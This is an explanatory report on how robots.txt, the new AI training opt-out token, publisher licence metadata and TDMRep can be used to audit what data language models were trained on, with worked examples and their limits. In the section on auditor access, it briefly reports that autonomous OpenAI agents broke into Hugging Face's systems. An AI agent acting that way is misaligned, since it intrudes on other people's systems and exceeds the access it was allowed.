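# Machine-readable provenance signals as a means of auditing AI training data

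## What an audit of training data has to show

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words of text, most of it copied from the public web. In an audit of training data, someone other than the team that built the model checks what the data contained. Few developers publish their training data, so auditors often must rely on indirect evidence. One possible source is provenance signals, which are software-readable marks that indicate where a piece of content comes from or how others may use it. The most familiar is robots.txt, a file at a fixed address on a website that lists which paths automated visitors may fetch. Other examples include licences in a page's metadata, signed histories inside image files and random strings planted in test questions.

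How much provenance signals can help depends on what the auditor is trying to prove and on what happens to a page on its way from the website to the model.

### From web page to model

A page enters the process when a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, saves a copy of it. Some developers run their own crawlers. Many also draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that releases regular snapshots of the web and stores each page with its address and date of capture.

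*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the later steps for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024. Software extracted the main text from each page's HTML. Filters then dropped spam and adult sites by address, and documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies cut the pool to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies, such as one article on several domains under different headers, cut it to 9.8 billion. The team kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies. A final pass removed passages that recurred across the pool and left 9.7 billion documents.

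Classifiers sorted the remaining material by topic and quality. The team discarded the worst and repeated some of the best up to seven times. The final mix contained 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty in the original snapshots.

Small changes to filter settings matter a good deal here. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) relaxed several customary filter rules in *CuraWeb*, for instance lowering the minimum length from 50 words to 25, and kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents. By their count, the customary rules would have kept only 12.7 billion.

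Developers then mix the web text with other material. Web pages supplied 76.1% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the main Olmo 3 mix. Academic PDFs supplied another 13.6%. The team fetched them with its own crawler, which obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls. Commercial mixes can be broader. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the training summaries that EU law requires lists public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data. Private datasets can include archives that a developer has licensed from publishers.

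Synthetic data, which is text written by another model, complicates an audit more than the other sources do. In the second stage of Olmo 3's training, which used 100 billion tokens, sources labelled synthetic made up about 57% of the total. Some were rewrites of web pages. One model turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and another wrote question-and-answer pairs from Wikipedia passages. A mark on the original page may not survive this rewriting. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) argues that once later models train on synthetic data, nobody can trace the rights holders whose work made it possible.

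The last step is training, which adjusts the model's weights, billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts the next token well. The weights contain no list of sources.

### Three questions that need different proof

An auditor may want to know whether a model was trained on hazardous material, such as instructions for making a weapon. Any copy of the content counts, regardless of its site, wording or licence terms. The reassuring answer is that the model was not trained on any, but a negative is hard to establish. *JoyAI-LLM Flash (2026)* describes a commercial pipeline in which a model screens web text for policy-prohibited data. Such a screen is evidence of effort, but an auditor would still need to know how much it misses.

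Benchmark leakage is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, which inflates a model's scores. One leaked question proves that leakage occurred, but to decide how far to discount a score, an auditor needs to know how many questions leaked and whether the answers came with them. The auditor also has to decide how closely training text must resemble a test question to count as leakage. The Olmo 3 team took each of the 7,500 problems in the training portion of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and generated 100 similar ones. In a trial run, this data raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. Using a benchmark's training portion is accepted practice, but a search for text resembling the test questions could well find data like this.

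Restricted data is material that sits behind a paywall or whose owner has refused or limited its use for training. An auditor has to establish which copy of a restricted text the developer took, when, and on what terms. Finding the text in the training data doesn't establish this, because the same news story may appear on a publisher's site that refuses AI training, on a partner's site that permits it, and in an archive the developer has paid for.

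For all of these questions, inclusion is easier to prove than exclusion. A single match in the dataset shows that something was included, but showing that it was excluded requires a search of all the data and some assurance that none was left out. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence (2026)*, a study of the open model OLMo 2, shows how much work this takes. The researchers needed documents the model had never seen, so they searched all 13 components of its released training data, 8.3 tebibytes in total, and discarded 156 candidates that overlapped with it. Even though the developer had published the data, the search caught only verbatim matches of 40 words or more and could have missed shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases.

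*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) makes the same distinction in its system for certifying training runs, which has separate queries for inclusion and exclusion. The certificate can support a claim that data was excluded because it logs every update to the model, so undeclared data would leave a gap or a mismatch.

The need for a full record has one partial exception, a statistical test that a dataset was *not* used. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) present the test in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*. Two models that were not trained on a dataset tend to rank the likelihood of its tokens in similar ways, and the rankings agree less if one of the models was trained on it. The test correctly ruled out membership for every dataset they tried. However, it works on whole datasets and cannot rule out training on a single article or dangerous protocol.

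### Declarations, records and model behaviour

An auditor can get evidence on these questions from the publisher, the developer or the model. The publisher's declarations are the easiest to collect, since anyone can read a robots.txt file. In the EU, they can also carry legal weight.

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to allow copying of lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text or data. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if rightholders have expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content.

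A declaration alone does not show what crawlers collected. A crawler may have ignored the declaration or collected the page years before it was posted. The CuraWeb dataset, for example, draws on snapshots from 2013 to 2024, so a refusal posted in 2025 came too late for every page in it. Another site may host the same text with no restriction, and as Hutiri and colleagues observe, a rights holder cannot attach an opt-out to every copy of a work on the internet. A filter may also have removed the page before training. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), a survey of opt-outs on 3.4 million European websites, measures what sites declare and leaves what crawlers do to a separate study.

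The developer's records are much more direct evidence of what a model was trained on. They include crawl logs, lists of sources, filter settings and the dataset itself. Courts already rely on such material. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US case about training on books, rested entirely on documents and company admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behaviour. The weakness of such records is that the audited party keeps them. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, therefore want developers to commit to their data cryptographically before training starts, because tests on the finished model cannot reliably confirm or refute the use of a particular record.

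Those after-the-fact tests provide the remaining kind of evidence, which comes from the trained model itself. The main technique is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data, usually based on whether the model finds the text unusually easy to predict. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, found a serious flaw in treating such results as proof about one document. They took 200 groups of near-identical news stories and trained many copies of a small model, varying at random whether the story under test was included. They set the test so that it should wrongly flag 1% of absent texts. When the exact story was absent but a near-copy was in the training data, the test flagged the absent story 99.70% of the time. For stories with no near-copies, the false-positive rate was roughly as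 expected.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. The same tests were very good at detecting that the model had seen *some* version of a story. That may be enough for hazardous material or leaked benchmark questions, but it isn't enough for restricted data, because the model may have learned the story from a licensed reprint.

Even the more modest conclusion is harder to reach on a commercial model than in this experiment, where Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model directly on the stories. Ertan and colleagues note that membership inference largely fails on pretraining data, because models are usually trained on each text only once. They also tested nine methods on fine-tuned models and found that the methods performed much worse when the developer had paraphrased the training text first.

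### What the auditor is allowed to see

Which of these kinds of evidence an auditor can use depends on access.

| Access | What the auditor holds | Use in a training-data audit |
|---|---|---|
| Public pages only | Websites, their signals, the developer's published summaries | Shows what publishers declared and what the developer chose or had to disclose |
| Model queries | Prompts and the model's replies | Can expose memorised passages |
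| Model internals | Token probabilities, activations or weights | Allows stronger statistical tests of membership |
| Dataset and logs | Training files, crawl logs, filter code and settings | Allows direct search, and proof of exclusion if the record is complete |

The usual labels for these levels are black-box (queries only), grey-box and white-box, but definitions of white-box differ. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* limits it to the model's weights, activations and architecture, and puts training data and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access (2026)* counts the training data as part of white-box access. An auditor who has negotiated white-box access could therefore find that it doesn't include the training data.

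Outsiders seldom get access to training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats the external regulator as the typical black-box investigator, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to training data as highly limited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives a recent example of restricted access in a different kind of inquiry. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

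Goyal and colleagues also found that extra queries and computing power can sometimes make up for limited access to a model. Their experiments covered fairness, manipulated audit evidence and lie detection. The finding seems unlikely to extend to proving that documents were excluded from training, because no number of queries can produce a full list of the training documents.

### How much a signal-based check can find

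Three terms describe how well a provenance signal serves an auditor. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant material that carries the signal. *Reliability* is how often the signal, or its absence, leads the auditor to the right conclusion. *Gaming* is setting, removing or evading a signal to mislead whoever relies on it. For example, a website can post a reservation over text it copied from someone else, and a developer can remove marks before anyone inspects the data.

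Coverage leads to a simple limit. Take the relevant documents that a dataset really does contain. The share of them that a signal-based check can find is at most:

**share found = coverage × share of signals that survive processing × share of the dataset the auditor can see**

A signal survives if the mark is still in the text, or if the dataset retains the page's address so the auditor can look up what the site declared at the time. Text extraction destroys marks in a page's HTML. Removing near-copies can delete the marked version and keep an unmarked one.

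Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the relevant documents carry a signal, half of those signals survive, and the auditor can see the whole dataset. The check then finds at most 0.30 × 0.50 × 1 = 15% of the relevant documents. If the auditor can see only a random tenth of the dataset, the check finds at most 1.5%.

Multiplying the three factors assumes that they are independent, so that signals on the relevant documents survive at the average rate and the visible part of the dataset is typical of the rest. Neither assumption is safe. A developer who chooses which files to show may choose clean ones. Coverage figures from the open web can also mislead, because documents may be left out of the dataset precisely because they carry a signal. In a random sample of Slovak domains, Lawenda found that sites blocking Common Crawl's crawler were far more common among those missing from the archive's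 lists than among those listed. If survival among the marked documents could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, then coverage of 30% would establish only that the share found is between 0 and 30%.

An empty result is weak evidence that a dataset contains no relevant documents. If each relevant document has a 15% chance of turning up, and the dataset contains five of them, the check misses all five with probability 0.85⁵, or about 44%. With twenty documents, the chance falls to about 4%. These figures hold only if each document is found or missed independently. But pages from one website share a robots.txt file and tend to be found or missed together, so the true chance of missing all twenty is higher.

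## Robots.txt and the shared AI training opt-out

Robots.txt is the oldest provenance signal on the web, and site owners used it informally from 1994. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published the rules for reading it as RFC 9309, the Robots Exclusion Protocol. The protocol covers which pages a crawler may fetch. Several newer signals cover what a developer may do with a page after it is fetched, and in October 2026 four large AI companies backed one of them.

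### How a crawler reads the file

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more User-agent lines, which name the crawlers it applies to, followed by Allow and Disallow lines, which each give the start of a path. A crawler follows the groups that name it, combining them if there are several. If no group names it, it follows the wildcard group, which is marked with an asterisk. When several rules match a path, the crawler applies the longest one, or the Allow rule if an Allow and a Disallow rule are equally long. It may visit any path that matches no rule.

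Take this short file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/press/
```

GPTBot is the crawler with which OpenAI collects training data. The file has a group under that name, so GPTBot uses it and disregards the first group. The results for three pages are:

- `/archive/1998/story.html` matches only the Disallow rule, so GPTBot should not fetch it.
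- `/archive/press/launch.html` matches both rules. The path in the Allow rule has 15 characters and the path in the Disallow rule has 9, so the page is open.
- `/drafts/memo.html` matches neither rule in GPTBot's group, so it is open too.

The last result would probably surprise the site's owner, who seems to have wanted to keep every crawler out of the drafts. By contrast, Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, has no group of its own and falls back on the wildcard, so it may fetch the whole archive but not the drafts. An auditor therefore has to check each combination of crawler and path separately.

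Under RFC 9309, robots.txt rules are not a form of access authorization. A server will usually still deliver a disallowed page to any program that requests it, so the rules work only if crawlers follow them.

The Disallow line above applies only to GPTBot's visits, so even if GPTBot obeys it, it doesn't cover a copy of the same page that OpenAI obtains from Common Crawl or a data vendor. A site owner also can't use it to permit search and refuse training unless the company runs a separate crawler for each.

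Google partly solved the second problem with Google-Extended, a name that site owners can put on a User-agent line even though no crawler uses it. Google's ordinary crawlers fetch the page, and the Google-Extended group determines whether Google may use it for its Gemini models. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that this one setting covers both training future models and grounding, which means supplying a page from the search index to a model while it answers a question.

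### Marks that address use

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large number of websites, introduced its Content Signals in 2025. They take the form of an extra line in robots.txt:

`Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`

A third label, `ai-input`, covers feeding content into a model as it answers. *AI.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026) describes the signals as deployed on millions of domains.

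Other signals apply to individual pages. DeviantArt, an online art community, introduced the tags `noai` and `noimageai` in 2022. A site puts them in a page's HTML, or in the header that the server sends with the page, to ask developers not to train on the page or its images. This suits platforms where thousands of people publish under one domain, because each page can have its own setting. The drawback for auditors is that text extraction removes the tags.

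Microsoft reused two page tags for the same purpose. In its 2023 post *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content*, the company told site owners that pages with neither a NOCACHE nor a NOARCHIVE tag might appear in Bing Chat answers and in the training data for its generative models. The tags originally controlled stored copies of pages in search results, so an auditor who finds one on a page can't tell whether the owner was thinking about AI.

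Two unrelated formats are called ai.txt. Spawning, a company that builds opt-out tools, published the first in 2023 as a file at `/ai.txt` that reserves text and data mining rights by file pattern. Cardillo proposed the second in June 2026 as a file at `/.well-known/ai.txt`. It has separate fields for training, scraping, indexing, caching, licence terms, attribution and exceptions for named crawlers. Another field can require AI companies to supply audit receipts, but Cardillo calls the file advisory. The format is a personal proposal with no standing at the IETF.

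Cardillo's defaults differ from those of most other formats. In an ai.txt file, a missing line on training means "deny", while a missing line on scraping, indexing or caching means "allow". In the IETF's own work, a missing line on training means the owner's preference is unknown. An auditor who applied one format's default to another would misread every site that omitted the line.

### The AI Preferences drafts

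The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group almost two years ago to replace this patchwork with a standard. The group has adopted two drafts, one that defines the uses a site can allow or refuse and one that defines how to attach those preferences to content.

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, a draft edited by Keller and Thomson (August 2026), defines AI model training as "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of an AI model", where the model produces synthetic content such as text or images. An asset is a digital file or a stream of data.

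On a plain reading, the definition covers fine-tuning as well as initial training, because both change the model's parameters. It excludes grounding, which doesn't change them, and classifiers that sort web pages by quality, which don't generate anything. With synthetic data, one model may rewrite a web page and another train on the rewrite. The second model's parameters then change in response to text that the site never published, and the definition doesn't settle whether the developer has "used" the original page.

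The definition has also changed. In December 2025, Keller and Thomson called the category "foundation model production" and limited it to training or fine-tuning a foundation model, a large model suited to many tasks. The label that a site would publish, `train-ai`, was the same in both versions, so the line `train-ai=n` can opt a site out of slightly different uses depending on whether it dates from late 2025 or late 2026.

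The only other category in the August draft is search, which covers applications that link users to the original page and excludes summaries. A site that allows search also allows a search engine to train models on its pages, provided the engine uses those models only for search. A page marked `train-ai=n, search=y` could therefore appear in a ranking model's training data without violating those preferences.

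Everything else is still unsettled. The IETF's July 2025 draft had five categories, including a broad one called "AI use" that the next version dropped. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group is close to agreement on training and has provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search, though it changed both texts after a meeting at the end of August. Discussion of inference and grounding is ongoing and contentious.

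Under the vocabulary draft, if a recipient finds conflicting statements about one asset, a single refusal outweighs any number of permissions. A contract can override this result, so a dataset may legitimately include a licensed copy of an asset whose public page carries a refusal.

The attachment draft supplies the carrier. Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *AI Preference Attachment*, define a Content-Usage line that a server can send in the header of each response, place in robots.txt, or both:

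`Content-Usage: train-ai=n`

In robots.txt, the line stating the AI preference belongs to a group of rules for particular crawlers, so a site can set different preferences for different crawlers. An early version of the IETF's *Content Usage Preferences* (2025) includes a sample file that lets one named crawler use everything for AI but refuses AI use to all others on most of the site. With such a file, whether the owner refused AI training depends on the crawler and the part of the site.

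Progress on this draft has been slow. In August 2026, *AIPREF Content-Usage*, a page by the website-analysis software vendor Lumar, listed it as lapsed, with no deployments beyond demonstrations. Cooper still counted it among the group's adopted drafts in November, however.

### The policy token

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a different solution. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. A site writes an ordinary group, but the User-agent line names a use of the content where it would normally name a crawler. Kelley calls this name a policy token. The draft's example is:

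```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

As usual, the longest matching rule applies. For pages under `/press-kit/`, that is the Allow rule, so the group's preference is in favour of training on those pages and against training on all others.

The token differs from a crawler's own rules in two ways. First, the wildcard group never applies to it, so a site owner who blocks all crawlers with `User-agent: *` and `Disallow: /` has not stated a preference about training. Sasson reports Kelley's point that no robots.txt file published before the draft states one. Second, the token doesn't affect crawling. If the owner of the earlier sample file added Kelley's group, GPTBot could still fetch `/archive/press/launch.html`, but OpenAI would know that the owner did not want the page used for training.

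This design is attractive because existing software can already read it. Google's parser drops lines it doesn't recognise, according to Sasson, so it would ignore a Content-Usage line until Google changed the code. But a group of rules under an unfamiliar name is normal in robots.txt, and a company only has to start looking for that name.

Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, which labels Kelley's as not endorsed and without formal standing. Cooper writes that individuals submit more than 1,000 such drafts a year. The working group may adopt Kelley's draft, merge it into the attachment draft or do neither. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) gives the draft's expiry date as 3 May 2027.

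### What the four companies promised

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the day Kelley submitted the draft, and that afternoon Kelley wrote to the working group's mailing list about Anthropic's plans.

| Company | Start date given | How it will treat the token |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | As a training preference, which a tag or header on a single page can override |
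| Google | "Early 2027" in its crawler documentation, "2027" in its blog post | As a block on Google-Extended, unless the file mentions Google-Extended explicitly |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | As an addition to its existing crawler controls, with details to follow |
| Anthropic | None | Work on support has begun |

Press reports disagree about Anthropic's support for the token. Owen (2026), in *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content*, cites The Verge as saying that only Anthropic already honours it. Sasson writes that Anthropic had announced nothing by 30 October. The best evidence is Kelley's message, quoted by Rijo, that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft". Kelley gave no completion date, so an auditor shouldn't assume that Anthropic was honouring the token in November 2026.

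Sources also disagree about Microsoft's dates. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Microsoft retires its NoArchive and NoCache preferences on 1 February 2027. Schwartz (2026), citing Microsoft's post in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, reports that Microsoft starts to honour the new preferences on 1 February and that site owners have until 1 March to replace the old tags. Sasson gives the same two dates as Schwartz.

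The retirement affects how to interpret old pages, because Microsoft will treat a NoArchive tag as an AI opt-out only until 1 March 2027. Sasson reports that if Microsoft detects a new training or grounding preference anywhere on a site before then, it will disregard the old tags on all of that site's pages. An owner who switches one section to the new preferences could therefore cancel the opt-out on the rest of the site.

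*Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes John Mueller of Google, who explains that Google will treat an opt-out through the token as a block on Google-Extended if the robots.txt file doesn't mention Google-Extended itself. Google-Extended also covers grounding, so a site that opts out this way disappears from the grounded answers in Google's Gemini apps. The owner can get back in by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that permits training too. Google offers a separate control for AI features in Search, but its help page directs owners who want to limit training back to Google-Extended.

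A single robots.txt file may therefore disallow training under the shared token and allow it under Google-Extended. If pages from that site appeared in Gemini's training data, Google would have followed its published rules. It is unclear whether the same would be true of OpenAI in the equivalent case. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says that existing crawler controls will continue to apply, but Sasson found no statement of which rule prevails when the token and a GPTBot group conflict.

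### Objections and replies

Alex Springer, technical lead at the publisher coalition SPUR, objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out. This isn't quite right under the vocabulary the token relies on, where a publisher's silence leaves the preference "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should then assume. But Springer has a point in practice. EU law permits mining unless the rightholder has reserved the use, so a developer there has good reason to treat an unknown preference as permission, and the token doesn't change that default.

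Springer also criticises the companies for backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it, which he calls "the antithesis" of the standards process. Mueller had already said, when he announced Google's support, that the company would continue to refine the proposal through the working group. Cooper thinks formal status may hardly matter. If the largest AI and search companies read the token and site owners adopt it, it could become the de facto standard whatever the group decides. Meta has not committed to it, though, so even a de facto standard would have a large gap.

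Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, calls the token "window dressing". He notes that the companies have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl. This is the most serious objection for an audit, since much training data comes from those sources. In principle, the token suits such data better than a rule naming a particular crawler, because it applies to the use of a page regardless of who fetched it. A developer could look up each page of a purchased dataset and drop those whose sites refuse training, but nothing obliges it to. Microsoft has described its commitment as honouring the preferences as it crawls, which seems to exclude pages collected by someone else's crawler. Bannister still sees some use in the token as one more control among many.

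Cooper's main complaint is that the token covers only training, while publishers increasingly worry about systems that retrieve their pages and answer from them. She finds it notable that Google and Microsoft, which together handle nearly all web searches, did not use the working group's search definition to let sites accept search and refuse training in one step. Microsoft has partly addressed this with its own grounding preference, which is separate from training. The omission has little direct effect on an audit of training data, but it harms the audit indirectly, because a publisher that needs traffic from Gemini may permit training it would rather refuse.

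### What a robots.txt file tells an auditor

A robots.txt file shows an auditor the preference that whoever controlled the server had attached to a path on a certain date. Keller and Thomson say that such a preference implies only that the server is its source, so a recipient can't assume anything more about whose wishes it reflects.

A site's operator controls its robots.txt file, but often someone else created the work hosted there. A novelist can't edit the file on a pirate site that hosts her book, and researchers who post a benchmark on a code-sharing platform depend on the platform's file. The file also doesn't identify a work or its author. Its rules apply to paths, so if the operator replaces the text at an address, the old preference covers the new text.

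Robots.txt is almost useless for identifying hazardous material. Its syntax has no way to state a reason for a restriction, so an auditor can't tell whether a laboratory that disallows `/protocols/` is protecting the public, its patents or its bandwidth. A site with dangerous content may also have no robots.txt file. An auditor could at most use a disallowed path as a hint about where to look.

Robots.txt is most useful for restricted data, where the auditor wants to know whether a developer took a page against the owner's stated wishes. In *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*, a draft from the Common Crawl Foundation, Vaughan (2026) separates several properties that people tend to lump together as "machine readable", among them whether software can find a signal, parse it, interpret it and verify it. Robots.txt is easy to find and parse because it has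 a fixed address and a simple grammar. It is harder to interpret, since the same token will have different consequences at Google and at Microsoft. Verification is the weakest point, because the file is unsigned and the owner can rewrite it at any time without leaving a trace in it.

A copy downloaded during the audit therefore proves very little about a page that a crawler collected in 2024. The auditor needs a copy from the time of the crawl, preferably one saved by a third party such as a web archive. Even that copy may differ from the one the crawler used. RFC 9309 says crawlers should not rely on a stored copy for more than 24 hours, so a crawler that follows this advice could still miss a refusal that the owner added on the morning of the crawl.

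A site's preferences about use can also change between the crawl and the training run, which may be months apart. Suppose a site permits training in March, a developer crawls it in April, the site posts a refusal in May and training begins in June. Under Microsoft's promise to honour preferences as it crawls, the April file would apply. An owner who reads the token literally, as a statement about training, would say the June file applies. The auditor would need dated copies of both, along with any page-level tags and the developer's published rules at the time.

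## Publisher text-mining links, rights reservations and licences

A robots.txt rule applies to a path on one website, so it doesn't cover a copy of an article posted elsewhere. Academic papers are often copied this way. *Metadata for rights reservation & beyond* (Bakos, 2025), a presentation for a working group of academic publishers, describes a user who downloads a paper from the publisher's site and stores it on another site, where the publisher's signals no longer apply. The group wanted terms that stay with the work. Publishers can register these terms in a public database under the work's identifier, or put marks in their pages and files.

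### Crossref records

Crossref is a non-profit organisation that registers DOIs (digital object identifiers), the permanent identifiers of scholarly articles, books and chapters. Its members, mostly publishers, deposit a metadata record for each work. A record can include licence URLs and links to the text, which Crossref doesn't hold.

Each full-text link has an intended use. A link marked `text-mining` points machines to a copy for automated analysis, while other links serve plagiarism checks. A licence address points to a page of terms. It can have a label, such as `tdm` for text and data mining or `vor` for the version of record (the publisher's final version). It can also have a start date, because some publishers change an article's terms over time. An article might be under the publisher's own terms for a year and then under an open licence, so an auditor has to compare the start date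 with the date the developer copied the article.

Crossref sets out how a program gets from a DOI to the text:

1. The program requests the record for the DOI.
2. It checks the record for a licence address and a full-text link.
3. It compares the licence with a list of licences its operator has approved.
4. If the licence is on the list, it follows the link and downloads the text.

Crossref's *Accessing full texts* illustrates the result with part of a record for a Springer Nature book:

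| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Licence for `tdm` | Springer Nature's general page on text and data mining |
| Licence for `vor` | The same page |
| Full-text link, type `application/pdf` | A PDF of the book on Springer's website |

A program can use this record to find the text and the page with the terms. But that page describes the publisher's general policy, so a person may still have to work out how it applies to this book. The example has no start date for either licence. Springer Nature could rewrite the page without changing the record, so the auditor would need a dated copy of the page as well.

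Another example in the guide, for an Elsevier title, has two text-mining links to the version of record, one for XML and one for plain text. STM (2025), a trade association for academic publishing, points out in its recommendations to publishers that a record can list several links and licences but can't tie a particular link to a particular licence. If a publisher offered the XML on stricter terms than the PDF, the record couldn't show which terms applied to which format.

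Crossref's published counts of works with full-text links and licences are old. *Evolving our support for text and data mining* gives 37.5 million works with both full-text links and mining licence information. *Helping researchers identify content they can text mine* gives more than 43 million with a full-text link and a licence, but its query accepts any kind of licence. In October 2025, the database had over 175 million records from 23,000 members, according to Crossref's *New tool to report on completeness of open research information globally*. If few records have lost their licences since the earlier counts, 43 million is a minimum for the current number, or about a quarter of the 2025 total.

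Coverage for the publishers in question matters more to an auditor than the average. Crossref's *Re-introducing participation reports to encourage best practices in open metadata* describes its public report for each member, which shows the percentage of the member's records with text-mining links and the percentage with licence addresses.

### Matching a dataset to licence terms

A DOI is useful for an audit mainly because it identifies a work wherever someone copies it. Publishers often print the DOI on a paper's first page, so it can survive text extraction, unlike an HTML tag. An auditor who has the dataset can collect the DOIs, request their metadata records and sort the papers by licence.

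Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 papers with DOIs. The records show an open licence for 4,000, a publisher's mining terms for 3,500 and no licence URL for 2,500. The auditor can ask the developer for the agreements that cover the 3,500 papers with mining terms. The 2,500 without a licence URL remain unresolved, because Crossref warns that a missing licence doesn't mean anyone may use the text without one.

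If an auditor already has a list of hazardous papers, searching for their DOIs may find copies on any site. The records can't supply that list, because the licence and link fields don't show whether a paper is hazardous.

Searching a dataset for a paper's DOI can produce false positives, because articles that cite the paper often include its DOI in their reference lists. The auditor has to separate a document's own DOI from those it cites, for instance by checking that the title in the DOI's record matches the title of the document.

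Multiple versions of an article cause a different error. A preprint usually has its own DOI and licence, and a university repository may hold the author's accepted manuscript under different terms. These texts can be almost identical to the published article. If a developer removes near-copies and keeps the preprint, an auditor who looks up the journal article's DOI will apply the wrong licence.

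Text-mining links are weaker evidence than licences. A link shows that the publisher offered machines a route to the text, but not that anyone used it. It doesn't guarantee access, because the publisher can require a subscription, a login or acceptance of a mining licence. Finding a paper in a dataset doesn't show that the developer used the link, since the developer could have taken a copy from a pirate site. Only the publisher's server logs or the developer's crawl logs would show whether the developer used it.

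### The TDM Reservation Protocol

The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, gives publishers a way to make the reservation that Article 4 of the EU copyright directive allows. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many web standards, wrote the protocol, though it is not itself a W3C standard. Le Meur (2022), in *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)*, the first version, defines two properties:

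- `tdm-reservation` is 1 if the rightsholder reserves the mining rights and 0 if anyone may mine the content without asking.
- `tdm-policy` is optional and gives the address of a page or file with contact details and licence terms.

A value of 1 reserves rights but is not a "no mining" signal, according to W3C's *Notes, September 30th, 2025* (2025). A publisher may be willing to sell a licence, so finding a reserved article in a training set is a reason to ask for the contract but does not by itself prove a breach.

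The reservation also doesn't bind everyone. Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. STM's sample policy file therefore contains two permissions, one with no conditions for Article 3 users and one that requires everyone else to obtain consent. An auditor has to know who made the copy and why, because a university might lawfully compile a corpus that a company would need permission to compile.

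A website can put the properties in three places: a `tdmrep.json` file in the site's `/.well-known/` directory, the header the server sends with each page, or a tag in the page's HTML. The header overrides the file, and the HTML tag overrides both. Versions from 2024 added marks inside EPUB and PDF files.

The site file is a list of rules. specification.website's *TDM reservation (TDMRep)*, a guide for web developers, gives this example:

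```
[
  { "location": "/", "tdm-reservation": 1 },
  { "location": "/press/*.jpg", "tdm-reservation": 0 }
]
```

The file is evidently meant to reserve the whole site except for press photographs. According to the guide, it follows the path-matching rules of robots.txt, under which the longer rule would take precedence and the photographs would not be reserved. But the 2022 specification defines the most specific match as "the first in sequence". The rule for `/` comes first and matches everything, so on that reading the photographs are reserved too. A publisher can avoid the problem by listing the narrower rule first. An auditor who finds a file like this should report the ambiguity.

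The value must be the integer 0 or 1, and software must treat anything else as if the property were unset. A publisher that writes `true`, `yes` or `reserved` has therefore not reserved its rights under the protocol. An unset property differs from a value of 0, but the effect under Article 4 is similar unless the rightsholder has reserved the rights in some other way. The file is also invalid if the list of rules isn't in square brackets, even when there is only one rule. A survey that only checks whether the file exists will overstate how many sites have reserved their rights.

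Marks inside PDFs address the problem of redistributed copies, but Wyatt (2026), in *Using TDMRep to license AI mining of PDFs*, calls the specification's treatment of PDFs vague and partly inaccurate. A PDF can carry metadata for the whole document and separate metadata for an image or an attached file. Merging two PDFs may leave marks from both in the result, and the specification has no rule for which one prevails. The PDF Association, for which Wyatt writes, recommends that software read only the document-level mark and remove the others. It also advises publishers to mark attached files separately, since an attachment loses the main document's mark when extracted.

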